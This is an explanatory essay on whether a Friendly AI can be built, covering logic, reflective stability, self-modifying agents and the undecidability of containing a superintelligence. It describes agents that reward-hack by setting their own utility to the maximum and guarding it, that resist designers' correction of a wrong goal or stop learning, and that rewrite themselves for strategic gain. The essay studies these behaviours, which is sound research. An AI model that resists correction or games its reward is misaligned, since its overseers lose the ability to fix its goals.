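# Whether a Friendly AI can be built, and what theory of justification would be needed to show it

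## What the question asks

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people and remain so as it modifies itself. This use of the term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a design study from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nobody has shown how to build such a system or proved that it can't be built.

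The question is difficult partly because of engineering and ethics, and partly because researchers do not agree on what counts as justification. Justification is whatever entitles a reasoner to believe a claim or rely on a process, such as a proof, a probability, a test result or an argument. A machine that rewrites itself has to decide whether to rely on its rewritten version, and its builders have to decide whether to rely on that decision, but neither has an agreed standard to use.

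### The term and its history

In 2001 Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by an AI's behavior. A Friendly AI benefits humans and does not harm them, from the time it can make real-world plans, even if its abilities later far exceed those of humans. A program that switches itself off as soon as it starts is easy to prove harmless, but it is not Friendly because it does no good. Yudkowsky also ruled out designs that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs, because he expected them to fail in the long term.

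He thought an AI might improve enormously and quickly, in part by modifying itself. Self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own program, goals or way of deciding, including building a replacement. The modified agent, or the replacement that takes over its task, is called the successor.

The 2001 text is deliberately loose about which actions count as Friendly. In one of its examples, a world's inhabitants fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side produces fewer accidents. A list of approved actions could not capture this, so the AI needs an aim and the ability to work out what that aim requires in circumstances its programmers never considered.

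Three years later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) divided the work into parts. One was to maintain an "abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system", meaning that whatever the system aims at stays the same through every change. Another was to choose something good for the AI to do, and Yudkowsky proposed what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. The part he called hard was designing an invariant that does not wipe out the human species as a side effect. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might end up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. He described maintaining the invariant, in a parenthesis, as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".

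Later work cast doubt on that parenthesis. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) still assumes that strong techniques could preserve an AI's values through a billion self-modifications in a row, but it limits the guarantee to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, excluding the results of those actions. *So You Want to Save the World*, an early list of open problems, reports his 2011 argument that existing decision theories run into difficulty with Löb's theorem, a result in logic, when an agent considers changing how it makes decisions. By 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff were circulating a draft on agents that approve the construction of similar agents, part of a series called Open Problems in Friendly AI. The announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), concedes that the search for a basic decision criterion for self-modifying agents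 that reason by probabilities "remains open". In October of that year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe more such problems.

None of these later texts shows that the invariant is unattainable. The difficulty arose when people tried to state exactly why an agent should accept its successor. That work continues in *Understanding Trust*, where Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time and offer what they call sketches of basic results. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use the newer term "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by "Friendly".

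### Possible, buildable, knowable

People who argue about Friendly AI often have different claims in mind. One is that a Friendly AI is possible, meaning that at least one program that a computer could run would be Friendly. Another is that people could build one with the time and understanding they are likely to have. The most demanding is that they could know beforehand, rather than just hope, that the AI they had built would be Friendly.

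Building a Friendly AI would show that one is possible, and so would knowing that a particular finished design is Friendly. A Friendly AI could be possible even if people could never build one, because Friendly programs might be too long or too strange for them to find. A team might also build one by luck and have no good reason to think it Friendly. Yudkowsky made this last distinction in 2001, when he described perfect software as both perfectly reliable and known by its designers to be so. He added in a footnote that a perfect Friendly AI gives its programmers no justified cause for anxiety, although a programmer who felt no anxiety would be a poor one.

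Surprisingly few arguments address whether a Friendly AI is possible. *So You Want to Save the World* briefly repeats one by Daniel Dewey. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few conditions of consistency acts as if maximising some numerical measure of value, so there may be a formal goal that people most prefer. An AI that has this goal would not want to lose it. Formal proof is reliable over many steps, so long chains of self-improvement could preserve the goal. Dewey concludes that a good outcome is "likely possible". The argument is only suggestive. The theorem applies only to those who meet its conditions, and the same paper notes that humans do not seem to have coherent preferences of the required kind. It also asks whether Friendly AI is a coherent idea at all, given how confused human values are. If there were no fact about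 what is good for people, no program could be Friendly, however well engineered. The step about proof is also weak, because it assumes that an agent can use proofs to vouch for its successors, which turned out to be difficult.

Other doubts concern the builders. The blog essay *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* doubts that anyone could design a superintelligence to stay friendly in all circumstances, or formally prove that it will. Designing and proving are separate achievements, and the essay's argument concerns only what people will do. It argues that science proceeds by trial and error, so superintelligence will probably emerge unexpectedly while someone is experimenting with advanced code. That may well be right, but a Friendly AI could still be possible, and a more patient civilisation might be able to build one.

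*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* objects that a proof of friendliness may be wrong. The objection rests on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to compute. For example, a mathematician who has checked a long proof once should not be certain of its conclusion. This is a good objection to claiming certainty in advance, but it does not show that a Friendly AI is impossible, because a system whose proof is faulty may still behave well.

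Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and critic of the Singularity Institute, conflated the claims in the opposite direction when he described its position in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). In his account, the institute holds that an advanced AI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably go through a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise in ability, and would be dangerous as a result. A missing proof changes what the builders know, and so how much risk they take in switching the machine on, but it does not make the machine hostile.

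Knowing whether an AI is Friendly matters because building one without that knowledge would be a gamble. Yudkowsky held in 2008 that testing cannot guarantee that an AI has acquired the intended values, and that a single mistake could be fatal. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want both a system that inspires confidence by appearing to work and "a solid formal understanding of why that confidence is justified". This understanding requires knowing precisely what problem the system should solve, and precisely why this particular system will solve it. They think only the first can be studied before practical smarter-than-human systems exist.

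### The logical vocabulary

Most attempts at such an understanding begin with mathematical logic. A formal system is a language with axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can check it without any insight.

Take a small system for addition. Write x′ for the number that comes right after x, so that 1 is 0′, 2 is 1′, and so on. There are two axioms:

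- (A) x + 0 = x
- (B) x + y′ = (x + y)′

The only rules are the usual ones for equality, which allow anyone to put numbers in place of the letters and to swap equals for equals. A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 then runs:

1. 2 + 0 = 2, by axiom A.
2. 2 + 1 = (2 + 0)′ = 2′ = 3, by axiom B and line 1.
3. 2 + 2 = (2 + 1)′ = 3′ = 4, by axiom B and line 2.

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Soundness is the stronger property. If we add a third axiom, 1 + 1 = 1, the system proves something false, so it is unsound. It also proves that 1 = 2, because axioms A and B still give 1 + 1 = 2. But it is still consistent, because all three axioms are true if every numeral names the same object, and axioms that can be true together never lead to a contradiction. An agent that reasoned in a system like this would never contradict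 itself but could still approve a disastrous successor.

Richer systems can express statements about their own proofs. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which extends the axioms above with multiplication, axioms for telling numbers apart, and a principle of induction. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number, and "n encodes a proof of φ" becomes a statement of arithmetic. Logicians write □φ for the statement that a proof of φ exists. The statement □(2 + 2 = 4) is true, and Peano arithmetic proves it, because the proof above can be encoded as the required number.

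The key formula is □φ → φ, which means that if a formal system proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who believes that the system is sound accepts this for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, the system itself can prove the formula only for those φ that it can already prove.

A function is computable if a person or machine could follow some fixed list of instructions, without judgement, to find its value for any input in finitely many steps. Addition is computable because we can apply axiom B repeatedly to reduce the right-hand number by one until it reaches zero, then apply axiom A to get the result. Checking a proof is also computable. Some functions are not computable, and the best-known example is the function that determines whether any given program ever halts.

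### What computation has and justification lacks

That last remark about halting would have been hard to state, let alone prove, before the 1930s. Mathematicians could show that a problem had a mechanical method of solution by producing one. To show that it had none, they would have had to rule out every possible method, and nobody had said exactly what a method was. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition, Church using a notation for functions and Turing an imaginary machine, and the two definitions pick out the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common form of the claim that now carries both names: a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Nobody can prove the thesis outright, because effective computation is an informal idea, but it is about as settled as anything in the subject, and it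 let people prove that certain problems have no mechanical solution.

It is reasonable to compare justification, in the case that matters for Friendly AI, to computation before it was formally defined. "This function can be computed" now has an exact and agreed meaning, but "this agent is justified in trusting its successor" still lacks one. Someone may propose a design and argue that its self-trust is reasonable. Without a definition, though, nobody can show that every design must fail, or show people who use "justified" differently that a given design has succeeded. This would explain why the debate has produced so few results that both sides accept.

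Formal theories of justification already exist. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (2024) defines trust in terms of a reasoner's attitudes to an object and the evidence that the object is trustworthy, and it supplies a proof system for the resulting logic. Philosophers were considering justification in machines by 1987, when *Epistemology and Artificial Intelligence*, a Princeton dissertation, asked what it means to say that a computer has reached an unjustified conclusion, that it "has reasoned as it ought not to have reasoned". But no agreed theory covers a reasoner that has to judge itself. Usually one party weighs evidence about another, whereas a machine about to rewrite itself must assess a later version of its reasoning using the same reasoning whose reliability is in question.

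Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the comparison with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 argument that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, could not be a mere machine. Poe reasoned that each step in algebra follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no move in chess follows necessarily from the position on the board. The argument was intelligent, but in 1950 Claude Shannon showed it was wrong by describing how a machine could in principle play by searching the tree of possible moves. Arguments that no machine could ever be entitled to trust its successor may be in the same position as Poe's, and so may confident arguments that one could.

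The story makes the optimistic case look slightly stronger than it is. Poe knew the rules of chess but lacked a method, whereas for self-trust the rules themselves are missing. The usual precedents, which *So You Want to Save the World* also cites, are all successes: Shannon on information, Kolmogorov on complexity, von Neumann and Morgenstern on rational choice. Such lists leave out vague concepts that never became exact. Justification may turn out to be several exact notions, none of which covers everything people wanted from it.

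### Six tests for a theory of justification

Even without a definition, we can state the requirements that one would have to meet. The requirements below bring together difficulties that researchers have mostly encountered one at a time.

1. It applies to the reasoner itself. A standard that works only for judging other things leaves out the case at issue. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* finds self-reference in a whole family of difficulties, among them AIs that tamper with their own reward and AIs that create dangerously different successors. In each, the criterion by which a process counts as having settled refers back to the process.

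2. It covers successors that the reasoner cannot predict. If an agent could work out in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the agent. Soares and Fallenstein credit this observation to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who named it the Vingean principle after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Engineers could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general who must run a whole war is a different problem, because the general's value lies in plans that nobody else thought of. Trust has to rest on how the successor reasons and what it aims at.

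3. It loses no strength over generations. Suppose that each self-modification carries an independent chance p of ruining the goal for good. The chance that the goal survives n modifications is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a billion and n at a billion, the figure from 2008, this comes to about 37 per cent. For 99 per cent, p must be near one in a hundred billion, and testing could confirm a rate that low only through hundreds of billions of trials without a failure. This is the main reason that *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives for wanting something like proof: if the axioms are true, a thousandth proof from them is as safe as the first. The sum assumes that failures are independent and that no later agent repairs them, and a theory might attack either assumption. Strength can also leak away in another manner, if each agent can accept only successors that reason from weaker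 assumptions than its own.

4. It licenses no falsehoods. A rule of trusting every successor passes the tests so far at no cost whatever. For a theory based on proof, this requirement is soundness. For one based on probability the natural counterpart is that claims held with 99 per cent confidence turn out true about 99 times in a hundred. Trusting nothing also passes, of course, which is why the requirement cannot stand alone.

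5. It handles an uncertain world. The proof-based work mostly pictures an agent whose surroundings are as crisp as the inside of a computer chip, and the 2013 announcement says openly that first-order logic, the language it uses, fits most real environments poorly. Ignorance of the world is only half of the matter. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box with an elaborate contraption inside that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly which contraption it is and still not know where the ball will come out, because the working-out takes too long. Standard probability theory makes no room for this second kind of ignorance, since it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. An agent studying the source code of its successor is in just that position.

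6. Someone can check it at feasible cost. A criterion that takes longer to apply than the universe will last entitles nobody to anything in practice. Failure here need not sink a theory at an early stage, though. Searching the full tree of chess moves is hopeless on any real computer, and *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* uses the same game to defend work on idealised agents: a person who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power has not understood the problem well enough to write a program that plays with less.

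## Reflective stability: when an agent would choose to keep its goals

An agent is reflectively stable if it can change its goals or its way of deciding but prefers not to. A Friendly AI needs something like this property, because otherwise it might give up its good goals the first time it rewrote itself.

A pocket calculator never changes its program, but it is not reflectively stable, because it has no way to change it and no preference about doing so. Engineers could similarly try to make an AI unable to change its goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expect that it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from finding a way to modify itself, so they look for agents that do not want to.

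An agent can be stable even if its reasoning or its goals are bad. It might keep its goals because it wrongly believes that any edit to its program would destroy it. An agent that reasons without mistakes might still be unstable, because it might find that some change to its goals is worth making. The AI that fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces would refuse if its programmers offered to make it care about people instead, because the change would mean fewer faces.

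### The argument for goal preservation

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions work towards it too. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and knows that he would kill them if he took it. If he did take the pill, he would be glad he had, but that does not affect his decision now.

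The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by their expected results, and it scores those results by its present goals.
2. It knows which actions would change its goals, and it can foresee how it would act afterwards.
3. A future self with the present goals would do more to achieve them than a future self with other goals.
4. The change brings no separate benefit, as judged by the present goals, that makes up for the loss.

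If all four premises hold, the agent will not change its goals, but each can fail. Gandhi may swallow the pill if the person offering it tells him it is aspirin, because the second premise is then false. He may also swallow it knowingly if someone promises to save a thousand strangers in return and to lock him up safely afterwards, which makes the fourth premise false.

For example, a machine that runs a clinic might have a utility function u, the rule that gives each outcome a score, that counts the patients treated in the coming year. It could replace u with v, which counts the forms filed. If it keeps u, it will treat 900 patients and file 200 forms. If it switches to v, it will treat 100 patients and file 5,000 forms.

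| How the machine scores the two futures | Keep u | Switch to v | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| By u (patients) | 900 | 100 | Keep |
| By v (forms) | 200 | 5,000 | Switch |
| Each by the function then in force | 900 | 5,000 | Switch |

The machine still has u when it makes the choice, so by the first premise it uses the first row and keeps u. The last row compares patients with forms, which makes sense only for a machine whose goal is a high score, whatever the score measures. The next part describes some real designs that come close to this.

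The same arithmetic shows that the argument guarantees little when a change is risky. Suppose an upgrade would let the machine treat 1,800 patients, but with probability q it would also replace u with v, and the machine would then treat only 100. The expected number of patients is 1,800 − 1,700q. This is more than 900 whenever q is below about 0.53, so the machine would accept an upgrade that gave it an even chance of losing its goal. It values keeping the goal only for the sake of patients, and on average the gamble lets it treat more of them. People who want an AI's goals to last through a billion changes need a much stronger guarantee.

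### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and either its next policy or its next utility function. It then receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors report. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. The model deliberately lets the agent modify itself in almost any way at any time, so that a proof that it will not misuse this power also covers agents with less power to modify themselves.

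A utility function in the model gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later scores count for less. Write hₖ for the history after k steps and uₖ for the utility function that the agent has at step k. Everitt and colleagues define three ways for an agent at the first step to value the future:

- A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …, which scores each step by the utility function it will have by then.
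- An ignorant agent maximises the expected value of u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, which uses only the present function, but it predicts the future as if its present policy would stay in charge whatever it did to itself.
- A realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but it predicts the future using the policies that it will really have after its modifications.

The hedonistic agent has an incentive to change its goals. Its best option is to install a function that gives every history a score of 1. With γ at 0.9, the sum is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible, whatever the agent does in the world. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for legal moves and for winning. The agent finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 by typing a command. From then on, it only has to make sure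 that nobody changes its utility back. In the worst case, such an agent cares about nothing except surviving in this state, and could be hard to stop.

The ignorant agent has no incentive to modify itself or to avoid being modified. It gives the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent, because it does not predict that the modification will affect its later actions. It can therefore wreck itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its own computer because its planning did not account for that possibility.

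Only the realistic agent has an incentive to avoid harmful self-modification. Suppose the agent is acting optimally by its original utility function u₁, and consider a successor policy that would act worse by u₁ after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, installing this successor would yield lower expected utility than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent would not install it. Any successor it does install must also act optimally by u₁, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice. The realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as making its code faster. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone because it would foresee that its altered self would play badly.

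Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had similarly argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that, under some usual assumptions, agents able to modify their utility functions will not choose to do so. Everitt and colleagues point out that his proof shows only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every best policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties. People who worry about safety need this stronger result because Hibbard's proof does not rule out other best policies that modify the utility function.

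The theorem is still weaker than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents score well on the original function, since such agents maximise it by definition. The agent must also know which of its actions modify it. To compare possible successors, it has to work out what each would do in every situation, and under the Vingean principle we should not expect it to manage this when the successor is smarter. The theorem thus shows what an agent with complete foresight would want. An agent without such foresight may want the same thing but have no good reason to think a particular successor will provide it.

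Designers may also want an agent to change its original utility function. Everitt and colleagues list several ways a realistic agent could disappoint its designers. If they specified u₁ wrongly, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to learn human values by updating its utility function, it will want to modify itself to stop learning, because the updates are harmful by the standard of its present function. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, since these usually lower its utility in the short term. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) treats conflict between an agent's utility function and the agent's own definition as a distinct problem, and proposes agents that model themselves to avoid it.

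### Four hard cases

Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, shows that an agent can keep its goals and still want to change how it decides. The agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist, which chooses acts by their effects, takes both boxes because its choice cannot change what is in them. It usually leaves with only a thousand dollars.

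Now suppose the agent learns today that the predictor will scan its program tonight. If it rewrites itself today to take only the closed box, the rewrite will cause the predictor to put the million in. The agent expects $1,000,000 from rewriting itself and $1,000 from staying as it is, so it rewrites itself. If the predictor had scanned its program yesterday, a rewrite today would gain it nothing. The agent would therefore choose a successor that takes only the closed box if the predictor scans after the rewrite, and both boxes if the predictor scanned before it.

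This agent keeps its goal of having money, but it is not reflectively stable because it preferred a different way of deciding. The case does not contradict the theorem for realistic agents, because Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's self-modifications cannot affect what it perceives. Here, the modification determines whether the agent finds a million dollars in the box. If others can read an agent's program, the agent may even have reason to change its goals. For example, if a kidnapper takes hostages only from agents that care about them, an agent might best serve its present goals by ceasing to care. Theories in which an agent commits to a whole policy in advance try to remove the motive for this kind of rewrite, and they belong with the probabilistic accounts of trust.

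Realistic valuation only partly solves the problem of an agent that rewards itself. The chess agent's original function is the reward it receives. A realistic version leaves that function alone, but it may still tamper with the chessboard program to make it send a full reward for every move. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and distinguish it from self-modification. The agent has stopped playing chess even though its goal is unchanged. To fix this, Hibbard proposed in the 2011 paper that the agent first infer a model of its surroundings from its observations, and then compute its utility from the state of the model. If the model represents the real game, tampering with the reward signal gains the agent nothing, because the model shows that it has not won.

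The repair raises another difficulty. The agent has to learn its model, so the designers must write the goal as a description that the agent will later match to something in the model. When the agent adopts a better model, it has to find the match again. Suppose its goal is to preserve as many bird species as possible, and its first model sorts birds into separate kinds. It then learns about a chain of populations in which each can breed with its neighbours but the two at the ends can't breed with each other. It could count the chain as one species or two. Both rules agree with the old way of counting in every case the old model covered, and the agent may protect different forests depending on which it adopts.

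The argument for goal preservation is not much help here, because it depends on scoring both options by the present utility function, which takes a list of separate kinds as its input. The agent has no preference for a wrong translation, but nothing in its goal identifies the right one. This problem does not arise in the model of Everitt and colleagues, because its utility functions apply directly to histories of actions and percepts, which do not change when the agent's understanding does. But nobody knows how to write down what is good for people in terms of raw sensor readings.

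The last case is an agent that means to keep its goals but makes a mistake. The theorem assumes that the agent starts with a perfectly optimal policy, whereas a real agent can only estimate how good each possible successor would be. Choosing the successor with the highest estimate favors overestimates. Suppose an agent considers a thousand edits, each of which would make it 1 point worse, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of a thousand such errors is typically about 3.2 points, so the most attractive edit will look like an improvement of about 2.2 points. The more edits the agent considers, the larger this error tends to be. The agent can protect itself by requiring a large estimated improvement before it accepts an edit, but it then needs to know how large.

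### When improvement erodes learning

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) takes the statistical theory of how far to trust a choice made on limited data and applies it to agents that modify themselves. The paper first circulated in October 2025 as *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, and a revised version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The tension in the first title is between what makes an agent accept an edit, which is a gain in utility on the evidence it has, and what it needs to keep learning from new evidence.

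The agent in their model learns to label examples using a rule from some family, and it can modify itself by changing the family. A family is learnable, in their sense, if a fixed number of examples is enough to find a rule that is probably close to the best in the family, whatever the source of the examples. Formally, for any positive ε and δ, some sample size m gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error is within ε of the best. A family is learnable only if its capacity is limited. Capacity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, a rule can label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so the family of such rules can label any two points in every way but can never label three points plus, minus, plus. Its VC dimension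 is therefore 2, and for degree d it is d + 1.

The main theorem concerns the union of all the families that the agent could reach by its own rule for accepting edits. This union is learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. If the capacity is at most K, the agent can use m examples to estimate the error of every rule in the union to within an amount proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/m), and so can tell good rules from bad. If the capacity is infinite, then for any sample size, some source of examples makes the learner fail. Wang and colleagues first stated the condition as a limit on each reachable family separately. Their revised version applies the limit to the union, because many families of small capacity can combine into one of unlimited capacity.

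An agent that accepts an edit only after formally proving that the edit will increase its immediate utility can still edit its way out of the learnable region, because each proof concerns only the evidence in hand. Wang and colleagues prove that some agents would actually do this, but their theorem about destructive agents covers only utility functions that include an explicit bonus for capacity. A designer could leave the bonus out. Capacity might still grow because richer families keep fitting the data in hand a little better, which is plausible but outside the theorem's scope.

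The proposed remedy is to accept an edit only if it meets two conditions. First, it must reduce error on a separate validation sample by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest possible gap between any allowed rule's error on the sample and its true error, and τ is a margin chosen in advance. The factor of 2 allows for such a gap in both the old rule and the new one. Second, the edit must keep the agent inside a fixed family whose capacity is below a cap, which may rise as the agent collects more data. With high probability, every edit that meets both conditions reduces the true error by at least τ, so the agent can't keep editing forever. If it starts with an error of 0.40, the best allowed rule has an error of 0.30, and τ is 0.02, it will accept at most five edits.

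The experiments are small and use synthetic data. In one, a program fitted polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30, to 150 training examples with 35 per cent of the labels flipped. A policy that accepted any added capacity as long as the training error did not rise ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for the policy with two gates. Wang and colleagues used five random seeds. In the other experiment, the family stayed fixed and the program could only continue training. Without a limit on the total size of its updates, the gap between test and training loss grew and stayed larger.

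The settings of the first experiment make it hard to know what the gates contributed. The cap on capacity was 31 and the highest degree was 30. If capacity there means the degree plus one, as it does for polynomials in one variable, the cap never ruled anything out and only the validation gate could reject edits. That gate also depended on a convenient choice of constant. With 60 validation examples and a cap of 31, the formula for ε gives about 0.75 before multiplying by the constant. If the constant were 1, an edit would have to reduce the error by 1.5, which is impossible because error cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues set the constant to 0.10, but the general theorem establishes only that some constant exists.

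An agent can also lose a guarantee without failing. Large neural networks often learn well with far more capacity than the theory would allow. The early version claimed that an agent that keeps adding capacity builds up a risk that nothing in its training could offset. The revised version claims only that, without a cap on capacity, no guarantee holds for every source of data.

Even so, the result identifies a problem that the argument for goal preservation leaves out. An agent could keep the same utility function through every edit while becoming worse at learning about the world, and so worse at achieving its goal. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human correction. Feedback from people is a kind of training data, so an agent that has made itself hard to teach may ignore it without wanting to resist. The realistic agent of Everitt and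 colleagues, by contrast, resists correction because of its goals. Builders would need a different remedy for each problem, and the two gates address only the failure to learn.

### One decision that outputs a program

Since every change can introduce errors, one proposal would leave the designers responsible for only a single choice. They would build a program that finds the best action for a given utility function, then give it the function they want and descriptions of the machine itself and the present state of the universe. The program would observe nothing and produce one output, probably another program to run next. The first AI might not even have a concept of time, because its successor could have one. The successor would also handle physics, hardware damage and all later self-modification. It would have the right goal because the first program would have chosen it as the best means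 to that goal.

This amounts to a realistic agent that takes one step, and it depends on the same assumption of perfect optimisation. A critic of the proposal pointed out that a real program would find a good successor but perhaps not the best one, and that this successor might do something slightly stupid when it built the next. After a trillion steps the result could be a disaster. The proposer accepted this, but suggested that the plan would still work if physics were perfectly known and the first AI used a proof checker, since mathematics stays true after a trillion steps. The critic replied that even then, an AI might fill the universe with machinery for working out what to do, while remaining provably faithful to its goal, and kill everyone before it reached a decision.

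Yudkowsky agreed that the plan doesn't deal with goal stability. In his view, it hides a problem that its proposer admits to not understanding, in the hope that the AI will solve it, and describes no algorithm known to do so. This seems right, because if the designers had a reason to trust that one decision, they would already have what they were looking for, a reason to trust an agent's choice of successor. The proposal does help to locate the problem, though, because a justification for trusting the first choice of successor would also cover later choices, provided that it still applies when the successor chooses in turn.

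### Stopping points that refer to themselves

An agent that keeps revising itself may eventually reach a state that it no longer wants to change. Stuart Armstrong's *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* warns against taking this as a sign of success. His main example is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's moral principles and particular judgements fit together. The person adjusts one to suit the other and stops when they see nothing left to adjust. To stop, they need only approve of their current values, judged by those same values, however far they have moved from their original ones. Many different sets of values could pass this test, including horrible ones.

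Errors make reflection more likely to end badly. Someone who values both individual freedom and the survival of traditional cultures struggles to reconcile them. Dropping one value altogether removes the conflict at once, and a person who has dropped a value has little reason to bring it back. A mistake can therefore make the process settle early and stay there.

The warning is stronger the more rarely a lost value returns. Suppose each round of revision has a 1 per cent chance of dropping a particular value and, once it is gone, a 10 per cent chance of restoring it. In the long run, the agent has the value about 91 per cent of the time. If nothing ever restores it, the agent will eventually lose it permanently, even though the chance of loss in each round is still only 1 per cent. Reflective stability prevents recovery, because a stable agent that has lost a value does not want it back.

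Armstrong suggests that designers could reduce the errors, specify the right values before the process starts, keep the agent from moving far from where it began, or work out what bad outcomes look like and rule them out. One suggestion for the last is to require that the final values be about as complex as human values. This would catch an agent that had become consistent by discarding most of its values, but not one whose values were complex and bad.

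## Whether computability theory rules out a proof of friendliness

Some writers argue that computability theory rules out a proof that an AI is friendly. Proving that an AI will never do harm means proving something about what a program will do, and Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can predict what programs will do. If this argument worked, there would be little point in looking for a theory of justification based on proof.

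### From halting to harm

The halting problem is to find one method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. If there were such a method, called Halts, someone could use it to write a program called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program P and uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if P would stop, and stops if P would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no such method exists. Mathematicians call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no single method answers it correctly for every input.

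The same goes for harm. Suppose a procedure called Harm could determine, for every program, whether it ever harms anyone. Take any program M and input x, run M where it cannot affect the outside world, and put both into a new program:

```
run M on x
do harm
```

The new program reaches its second line only if M stops. Harm would therefore classify it as harmful exactly when M stops on x, and anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. So Harm cannot exist either.

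Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that any property of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, is undecidable unless every program has the property or none does. Rice's theorem therefore covers far more than harm, but it does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which anyone can check.

Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, but harm can also depend on how long the program takes. Two programs can compute the same answer while one is so slow that a patient dies waiting. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. This does not affect the argument from the two-line program, which does not use Rice's theorem.

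### The case against containment

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They use the two-line program above to prove that the harming problem is undecidable (Theorem 1), meaning that no computable function Harm(R, D) gives the right answer for every program R and input D.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that its program can simulate a universal Turing machine, a single machine that can carry out any computation. They also assume that its input, the state of the world, includes everything such a machine could take as input, and that its language contains an operation that harms humans in a finite time. They state in Corollary 3 that the containment problem, which is to allow a program to run if and only if it will not harm humans, is incomputable.

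Alfonseca and colleagues explain that no single algorithm solves every instance of this problem, and add that in practice we must accept, at best, an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The second claim does not follow from the first, because a checker can avoid errors by sometimes giving no verdict. It could approve a program only when it finds a proof, in a sound formal system, that the program is harmless. It would then never approve a harmful program, although it would fail to approve some harmless ones.

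Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the limit more carefully. No algorithm for certifying the safety of highly expressive AIs can be infallible, complete and tractable at once, where "complete" means that it certifies every safe system. Completeness is the obvious requirement to give up if a single mistaken approval could be fatal.

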